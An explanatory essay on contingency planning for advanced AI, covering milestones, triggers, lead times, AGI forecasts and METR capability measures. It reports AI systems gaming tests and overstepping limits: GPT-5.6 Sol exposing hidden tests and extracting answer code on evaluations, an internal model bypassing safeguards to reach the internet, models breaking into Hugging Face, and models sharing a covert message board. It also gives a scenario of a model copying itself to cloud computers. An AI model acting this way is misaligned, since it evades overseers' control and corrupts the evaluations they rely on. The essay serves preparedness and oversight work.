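# Contingency plans for advanced AI: milestones, actions and prepared responses

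## What a contingency plan for advanced AI contains

A contingency plan for advanced AI specifies in advance who will do what if certain conditions arise. Some of these conditions are stages in technical progress, such as the point at which AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Others are sudden events, such as a thief copying a company's most capable model or a government ordering the company to withdraw it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of planning through American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection, and argue that nobody has yet applied it seriously to AI.

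Much of the literature looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ. A background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) defines it as AI that does the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled person. Experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. It makes early planning harder but also more necessary, since a crisis could come before the experts agree. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that AGI researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have repeatedly found that people must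 develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes.

### Advanced AI in late 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The few companies that build them include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that stops for a few months can therefore lose its place, and any plan that asks a developer to stop has to account for that.

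AI systems also do part of the work of building their successors. They write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI R&D automation means the share of AI research and development that AI systems do, or how much they speed it up. Under an experimental rule described in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of later models.

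Developers have already interrupted their own work. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as Lotz reports. Anthropic then postponed pretraining of its next model (the longest and most expensive stage of building one) from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions), and that no incident prompted the delay. The American government has also intervened. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline to comply with an export-control directive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

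### The parts of a plan

A milestone is a stage of AI progress that, according to the plan, changes what people should do. At a round table that the Federation of American Scientists held in the US Capitol in September 2025, participants wanted policymakers to define milestones by AI's real-world abilities: automating large parts of research, operating alone over long periods, or contributing to military decisions. They thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to any of these abilities.

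An indicator is a quantity people measure to judge whether AI is near or has reached a milestone. One example is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A trigger is an indicator value or event at which an action in the plan must start. Each action has an owner, a named person or body with the responsibility and authority to take it. Each action also has a lead time, which is the time from the decision to start it until it takes effect.

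One row of a plan, with figures invented for illustration, might look like this:

| Milestone | Indicator | Trigger | Action | Owner | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most of a developer's research | Share of research projects that AI systems carry out with little human help | An independent evaluator reports a share above 50% | Move all training of new models onto isolated computers, starting within 30 days | The developer's head of security | Four months |

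A contingency plan might specify that if an independent evaluator reports that AI systems carry out more than half of the research projects, the head of security starts moving training onto isolated computers within 30 days.

A weak entry in any one cell undermines the whole row. For triggers, the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which concerns the powers American governors might claim in an AI emergency, asks for objective and verifiable findings. A laboratory's internal warning should not suffice without independent scrutiny. The example therefore relies on an outside evaluator, which is slower because evaluators need access and their reports arrive after the fact. A head of security who needs the chief executive's consent to spend the money or interrupt a training run should not be named as the owner. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that, long before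 AI reaches a threshold, a government should have settled who will act, what powers and money they will have, and which experts they can call on.

Lead time is the easiest part to leave out, but ignoring it can put the trigger too late. Suppose the share of AI-run research rises by five percentage points a month. If the head of security takes the full 30 days to start and the move to isolated computers takes four months, the share rises 25 points, from 50% to about 75%, before the move is complete. If the developer needs the isolated computers by the time the share reaches 60%, the trigger should be set at about 35%.

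Public documents rarely give real lead times, but Anthropic's delay offers some indication. The company allowed at least six weeks for its improvements, decided to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and may extend the delay if it is disappointed with progress by January. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios. They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the capability within the scenario's timescale unless it had actively prepared. Their general finding is plausible, although the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and the team itself supplied the ratings, at most two for each.

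A plan needs conditions for ending each action as well as for starting it, and planners forget the ending conditions more often. The Cato Institute gives an example from COVID-19. Pennsylvania's voters didn't limit emergency declarations to 21 days, unless extended by the legislature, until 2021, after the governor had used the emergency powers. In the row above, the plan would have to add what evidence would allow training to move off the isolated computers.

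A developer that promises to carry out a row of this kind makes an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system shows a stated capability. The advantage is that nobody has to predict when the capability will appear. Some useful actions need no trigger because they are worth taking however AI develops. The participants in the Capitol put war games and secure channels for reporting incidents among these "no-regret" actions. A plan should schedule them to start immediately.

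### Gradual progress and sudden events

Milestones suit changes that somebody can observe. The round table's speakers expected the important capabilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, and nothing automatically alerts people when the share of research run by AI rises from 40% to 60%. Without a milestone, each month looks much like the last, and there is never a set time to decide to act.

Other events happen without any warning from capability measures. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to the commentator thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI detected only afterwards that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months. A more accurate measure of the models' abilities would not have revealed the board. A table of capability thresholds also does not cover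 government orders such as the June directive, which came in the same week that Anthropic released one of the two models widely.

A plan contains prepared responses for events like these. A scenario describes a possible event or course of events, and a prepared response is the set of steps agreed in advance for one scenario. A scenario does not have to be likely. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the scenarios in the company's own exercises "are not treated as inevitable", according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. If this happened today, planners would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to make a cloud company shut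 the machines down. A prepared response consists mostly of the answers to these questions, with names and telephone numbers.

That example is a case of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Another group of scenarios involves government control, ranging from binding orders to nationalisation, where a state takes ownership of a company. This group also includes the centralised project, a single AGI development effort under a government's direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines such a project for the United States.

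The two halves of a plan depend on each other. The theft of a model that can do a researcher's job is more serious than the theft of one that can only assist, so the owners should review their prepared responses each time a milestone is reached. And a response that needs new legal powers or trained staff is useless unless someone has obtained them beforehand, either because of an earlier milestone or as a no-regret action.

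### Documents that resemble a contingency plan

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a forecast written as a story about the near future. A forecast assigns nobody a task and offers little guidance if events turn out differently. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action instead. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* stresses this difference.

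A strategy assigns tasks, but it does so to pursue an aim, and its measures begin because a government has adopted them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to win the AI race, lists over 90 measures, according to a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. It lacks the conditional part of a contingency plan, which would set out how to change course if AI reached some milestone sooner than expected or a developer lost control of a model. The law professor Michael Kelly (2025) went further in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, arguing that the plan amplifies the danger of AGI emerging before its developers are fully prepared to contain it.

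Safety frameworks come closest to a contingency plan. These are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They have milestones, triggers and actions, but each applies only to the company that wrote it. A developer cannot use its framework to assign work to a government or a rival, and a capability threshold does not help when a state orders the developer to hand over a model. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

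An incident-response manual covers what to do once something has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) and the earlier RAND and Apollo Research documents it cites deal with one kind of emergency. Such documents can supply a prepared response, but they leave out other scenarios and the slow changes that call for action before anything has gone wrong.

### Who can hold a plan

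A developer has the most direct power over its own models. It can delay training, restrict internal use or hold back a release without asking anyone. According to Rojas, Anthropic did all three in 2026. OpenAI confirms that its teams work through scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment to Axios on its planning. The Axios report also suggests that much of the industry's scenario work concerns the political aftermath of a disaster, especially how to educate members of Congress, rather than how to prevent one.

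No developer can bind its competitors. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Amodei proposes legislation, which he calls the only way to secure widespread compliance, as translated in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

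Governments can compel action, but a plan can rarely name just "the government" as the owner of an action, because the branches work under different limits. The June directive came from the executive. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so a plan that relies on Congress to overrule the president needs many Republican votes.

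In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for systemic risks from future AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had already recommended such plans as a way to speed up policy. The job now belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's duties as including "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", where SI means superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in virtually every cognitive field. The Force's first known deadlines are calendar dates that don't depend on what AI can do by then, though the steps themselves may well be useful. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies have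 promised internal monitoring teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

Research and funding organisations have no authority over anyone else. Wiblin's plan, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is largely a list of things that Congress should do, and Congress has not agreed to take responsibility for any of them. Such an organisation's own contingency plan has to consist of actions within its power: which staff it will move, which grants it will release, which measurements it will publish and whom it will brief when a trigger fires. These actions can still matter a great deal, because the independent evaluator in the example row is likely to be an organisation of this kind.

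A group of states can in principle act across the several countries where a model's developers, chips and data centres may be located. Negele, Juijn and colleagues, in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, argue that Europe needs a preparedness plan of this sort. But the members keep most of the powers and have to agree before using them together. The group therefore needs more time to act than a company that can halt its own training run, so its triggers have to be set earlier.

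## Why plan by conditions rather than by dates

A plan based on dates might have a developer isolate training by June 2028 and brief the government by September. The case for using conditions instead rests on four claims. First, nobody can say with confidence when AGI will arrive. Second, there may be little time to decide once the signs appear. Third, some useful actions take longer than that. Fourth, people choose better, or at least faster, when they have settled the choice beforehand. The evidence is good for the first claim and weakest for the fourth.

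### How far the forecasts diverge

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events). Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and about 1,800 people had answered it by March 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in November.

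| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists (median probability 80%) | Experts: median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047 |
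| Metaculus, July 2026 | A single system that passes a long Turing test and several other tests | None | Median October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus's criteria, describes a two-hour test in which human judges try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which lags behind, and that a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The forecasters also seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI. Their median has moved little, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and then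 to October 2032 in Metaculus's own list of questions in July. But the spread was wide, with the middle half of the probability in the October 2025 forecast running from 2028 to 2045.

Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table. Being better than top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but Lifland and colleagues expect it far sooner. Multiplying the expert panel's 80% by its conditional quartile gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is only a guide because the two figures are medians of separate answers. The panel's cost limits and its requirement for a commercial product would add some delay, but hardly a decade.

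Some of the gap comes from newer evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) six months after the survey. The report led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts more than any other source did. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

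In August, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of that scenario. In August, this had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model, and they could not reach firm conclusions about where the model had gone wrong. A plan based on the group's August dates would have needed rewriting by November.

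Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive move both later and earlier. The charts in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* show that most forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, lead forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

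Recent experience favors the forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, with superforecasters among the worst. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. That is a reason for planners to take early dates seriously, but success in predicting the next year or so is weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Lifland and colleagues' methods give mostly similar dates, between early 2027 and mid-2028, for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. The experts on the panel evidently extrapolate differently. The uncertainty is deep because the two groups disagree about how to model AI progress as well as about the numbers.

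### How much warning there may be

According to METR's reading of the benchmarks, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. If a planner in 2025 had expected a year to pass between two milestones, the interval at the new pace would be about six months, and any later dates in the plan would be wrong too. A plan that tied actions to conditions would keep its order of actions, although the people carrying it out would have to work faster.

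The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

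Recognising a sign also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Ajeya Cotra of METR was less tentative, writing in a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

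The time for deciding may not be short. Progress could slow, or the remaining research could prove harder to automate than the tasks in METR's index. But a serious chance of a short interval is enough for the argument to hold. Planners who prepare for a short interval may make some preparations earlier than necessary, but those who wrongly expect a long one cannot recover the lost time. This favours making the preparations that take little money or effort now. It does not favour stopping training now, which could lose a developer its place in the market. A trigger is most useful for actions that carry this kind of risk.

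### Actions that take longer than the warning

After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took 29 years to bring the Thames Barrier into operation. Officials argued over designs and shipping, Parliament passed an act in 1972, and construction took most of the following decade. Even a perfect forecast a week before a flood would have come too late to start building a barrier.

Security is the clearest case of this in AI. *AI 2027* described a leading company that could resist criminal syndicates and disloyal employees by mid-2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, because neither was yet secure against AI agents. The group acknowledged that it was unclear how to count such agents, and that the companies might rate better on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A small pilot by Mengesha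 and colleagues suggests that governments may face similar delays.

Many other actions are quick. A developer can stop a training run the same day, so it needs no early trigger. For slow actions, a forecast of 2027 may leave no time to wait for a trigger. If isolating a company's computers takes 18 months and the company believes Lifland and colleagues' forecast, it should start now.

### Choosing beforehand

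Surgery offers an unusually direct test of prepared responses. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. The teams had checklists in some emergencies and worked from memory in others. They missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

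Doctors already knew which steps were right, though, whereas nobody yet knows the right steps for dealing with an AI model that has copied itself onto rented computers. The trial is good evidence for settling the routine parts of a response in advance, such as whom to call and who may order a shutdown. It is much weaker evidence that a board in 2026 will make a better decision about pausing in 2028 than the 2028 board would with two more years of information.

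Incentives are another reason to choose early. Mengesha and colleagues note that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces a developer's promises. A company about to make a profitable release is in a poor position to judge impartially whether it should pause. An earlier commitment doesn't remove the pressure, but it gives regulators, employees and the public something to hold the company to.

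### Planning around assumptions

In much government preparation, officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and criticise the UK's National Security Risk Assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. An official who believes the expert panel's median of 2050 could therefore leave AGI out, while one who believes Lifland and colleagues would have to treat it as urgent. The alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", is to prepare for several futures and revise the plan as agreed signs appear.

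Assumption-based planning is an early method of this kind. Dewar, Builder and colleagues set it out for the US Army in a RAND report, *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), and Dewar later expanded it into a book. Planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions on which it depends. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each assumption that is both, planners add a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold showing that the assumption is becoming more likely to fail. A shaping action is meant to influence whether it fails, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it fails anyway.

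Suppose a developer's plan assumes that AI will speed up its research by at most 50%. The signpost could be an outside estimate that research is moving at more than 1.5 times its earlier pace. A shaping action would be to limit the use of new models in research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. A hedging action would be to build isolated computers before anyone knows whether the developer will need them. METR's central estimate would have passed this signpost, but the low end of its range would not have, so the developer would also have to say in advance which figure counts.

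Planners using this method don't need to estimate the probability of AGI in any particular year. Its weakness is that they can only examine the assumptions they notice, and those shared by everyone in a company are the hardest to notice. A laboratory's staff may assume that rivals will slow down if asked, or that the government will leave the company in private hands, and never write this down. Outsiders can help identify such assumptions.

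### Adaptive pathways and the Thames Estuary

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) took the idea further by planning a whole sequence of actions, using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as its case. For each action, planners find the tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. A dyke, for instance, might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners then work out which other actions could take over at that point and draw the possible sequences as a diagram resembling a metro map. They choose a first action that leaves good options for later and decide what to monitor so that they know when to change.

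In this method the tipping point is a condition, and planners use scenarios only to estimate when it will be met. Half a metre of sea-level rise might come in 2060 in one scenario and in 2100 in another. If the sea rises faster than expected, planners have to change lines sooner, but the map remains valid.

The best-known plan based on conditions rather than dates is the one for protecting London from flooding. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to give full protection until 2030. The sea then rose more slowly than they had allowed for, and the Environment Agency, which runs the Barrier, now expects it to last until about 2070. A government that had stuck to the original date would have replaced it decades too soon.

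The Agency published *Thames Estuary 2100* in 2012. Its planners considered a rise in water levels of about 90 centimetres by 2100 in the central case and 2.7 metres in an extreme one, without trying to settle which was right. *Addressing 'Deep' Uncertainty over Long-Term Climate in Major Infrastructure Projects* (Ranger, Reeder and Lowe, 2013) describes how the planners asked how large a rise each measure could handle. They could raise the river walls, rotate the Barrier's gates further so that they stand higher, store floodwater on land beside the estuary, or build a new barrier downstream. For the most extreme rise, they considered a barrage, a permanent dam across the river.

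Each set of measures is adequate up to some water level. The planners estimate when the river might reach that level, then count back the years needed to design, approve and build the next set. This gives them the latest safe date for a decision, and that date changes whenever the observed rise speeds up or slows down.

The Agency watches ten indicators, among them sea level, the condition of the walls, building on the flood plain and the number of times it closes the Barrier. Engineers want to keep closures to about 50 a year, because the gates need time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 the Agency closed the Barrier 50 times, mostly to keep the tide out while heavy rain drained down the river. It did not start building a new barrier because of one wet winter, and a useful indicator has to distinguish a trend from a single bad season.

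The plan still uses dates. The Agency reviews it fully every ten years, and in 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It must also choose the long-term option for the Barrier by 2040. The Agency recalculates these deadlines from the evidence. Even when it would be foolish to fix a date for action, setting a date for the next review is valuable because it ensures that someone checks whether the conditions for acting have been met.

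AI planners can copy this structure, but their circumstances differ from the Agency's. Anyone can read a tide gauge, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Sea level rises by millimetres a year, whereas AI forecasters can change their central estimate by a year or so within three months. A review every ten years would therefore be useless for an AI plan, which needs reviews every few weeks or months by people who are entitled to see the data.

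### Objections to planning by conditions

A detailed plan may focus attention on the wrong future. Britain's preparations for influenza before COVID-19 are the usual example. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, Lifland acknowledged that a scenario becomes less likely to come true as it gets more detailed, but he still thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities. His group's later scoring of the scenario partly supports him. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies by mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened, but the scenario also gave the group a trajectory for measuring the pace of progress.

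A plan based on conditions commits planners to less than a scenario does, but they can still choose the wrong thing to measure. The AI Futures Project used a survey to track how prominent AI had become in public life. By August 2026 the survey showed no progress, although the group thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier. Any action that depended on that survey would not have started. Planners can reduce this risk by using several indicators for each milestone and by letting a named person start the action when the indicators have obviously failed.

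Plans can also give false assurance. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called some of them "fantasy documents", written to persuade the public that an organisation controls a danger when it doesn't. His examples include oil-spill plans in Alaska, where the pipeline operator had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the operator's response barge was out of service and the equipment took more than twice as long to arrive. An unannounced drill would have exposed the problem for a fraction of the cost of the clean-up. An AI plan that no one has rehearsed deserves no more trust than the Alaskan plan did.

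Announcing a milestone may also encourage companies and rival states to race towards it, for example if a government says it will treat AI-run research as the decisive stage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race mathematically. In the model, each team can move faster by skimping on safety, and the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Published indicators provide that information. Anthropic gave a related reason for its redactions, telling METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

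Contingency plans seem unlikely to add much to the AI race in late 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI already has a public target of March 2028 for building an AI researcher, and investors can judge what such a system would be worth without a government document. A milestone that brings new restrictions may instead tempt developers to stay just below it on paper. For example, a developer could split a research project so that a human formally leads each part. This seems the more serious risk, and a reason to have outsiders do the measuring. They could tell the public whether a developer has crossed the threshold without publishing the methods it used.

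The last objection is that good judgement may do better than any rule. Economists have argued over this since *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people expect that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build. A government free to choose the best action at every moment ends up with a worse result than one that had bound itself. A developer that promises to pause but reconsiders when the time comes has the same problem, since its rivals and staff can see what it will probably do.

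The economic argument depends on the government knowing which rule is right. The future of AI is too unfamiliar for anyone to know that, and a rigid rule could force a developer to halt safety research or hand a lead to a less careful rival. John Taylor's *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993) proposed the best-known rule for setting interest rates, but he did not want central bankers to follow it mechanically. A plan can leave similar room for judgment by having the action start automatically at the trigger but letting its owner stop it for reasons given publicly.

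Any rule, strict or loose, needs someone to judge whether its condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about the July models. If a plan had required both to agree before anyone acted, no action would have started by November. It would be better to name in advance whose judgment counts, and to begin the cheaper actions as soon as one qualified evaluator thinks it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold.

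## Which milestones can be measured

Before planners name someone to judge whether AI has reached a milestone, they need to give that person something to measure. A good indicator passes five tests:

- It bears on a decision, so somebody named in the plan would act differently if the value changed.
- People can observe it while there is still time to carry out the action.
- The people who must act on it trust whoever measures it.
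- Neither a developer nor an AI model can easily game it.
- A given value means much the same next year as it does now.

No indicator available in late 2026 passes all five. The measures most relevant to decisions come from inside the companies, and outsiders can seldom check them. Anyone can check a public test, but developers can train their models for it.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%. METR runs each model as an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon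 of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, so a plan has to specify which horizon it uses.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The unit suits planners because a head of security can picture an AI that does a week's work alone more easily than one that scores 170 on an index.

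The measure becomes unreliable at the top of its range, because METR can locate h only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few tasks that long, and METR often had to guess how long they would take a human. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If a plan had set its trigger at eight hours, a single release would have taken AI from well below it to well above it.

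### The GPT-5.6 Sol reading

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

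| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a plan required a developer to isolate its training computers once the horizon passed 40 hours. Sol's horizon would be well below that threshold under METR's standard method, but above it if METR discarded the cheating attempts. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

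For a plan about when AI can replace researchers, it seems best to count cheating as failure, because an unsolved research problem has no answer key to find. This method may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. For a plan about loss of control, the cheating itself matters more than the horizon, although METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. Planners should choose the scoring rule before the test so that a developer can't wait for all three figures and quote the one that suits it.

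METR has since extended its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, when a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Human grading like this is harder to game than an automatic score, but it is slow and produces too few results to establish a trend.

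### Horizons in real work

A model can have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and a much shorter one on office work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents completed its own research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

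Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below even METR's lowest estimate for Sol, but the doubling time of about five months is close to METR's. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely changes from about 15 minutes, but estimating it requires extrapolating to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI measured.

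Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is persuasive about the overstatement, but his evidence that the gap is widening concerns the 80% horizon from June to October. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have improved much faster at succeeding half the time than at succeeding reliably. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful for planning around unsupervised agents, while the 50% horizon is more useful if a researcher can launch ten attempts and keep the best.

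### Combined scores and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. For a milestone about AI research, the software engineering score is probably more relevant than the overall score.

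The points on this scale have no natural meaning, so nobody can tell from a score of 180 alone what a model could do. The index also leans towards work that computers can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

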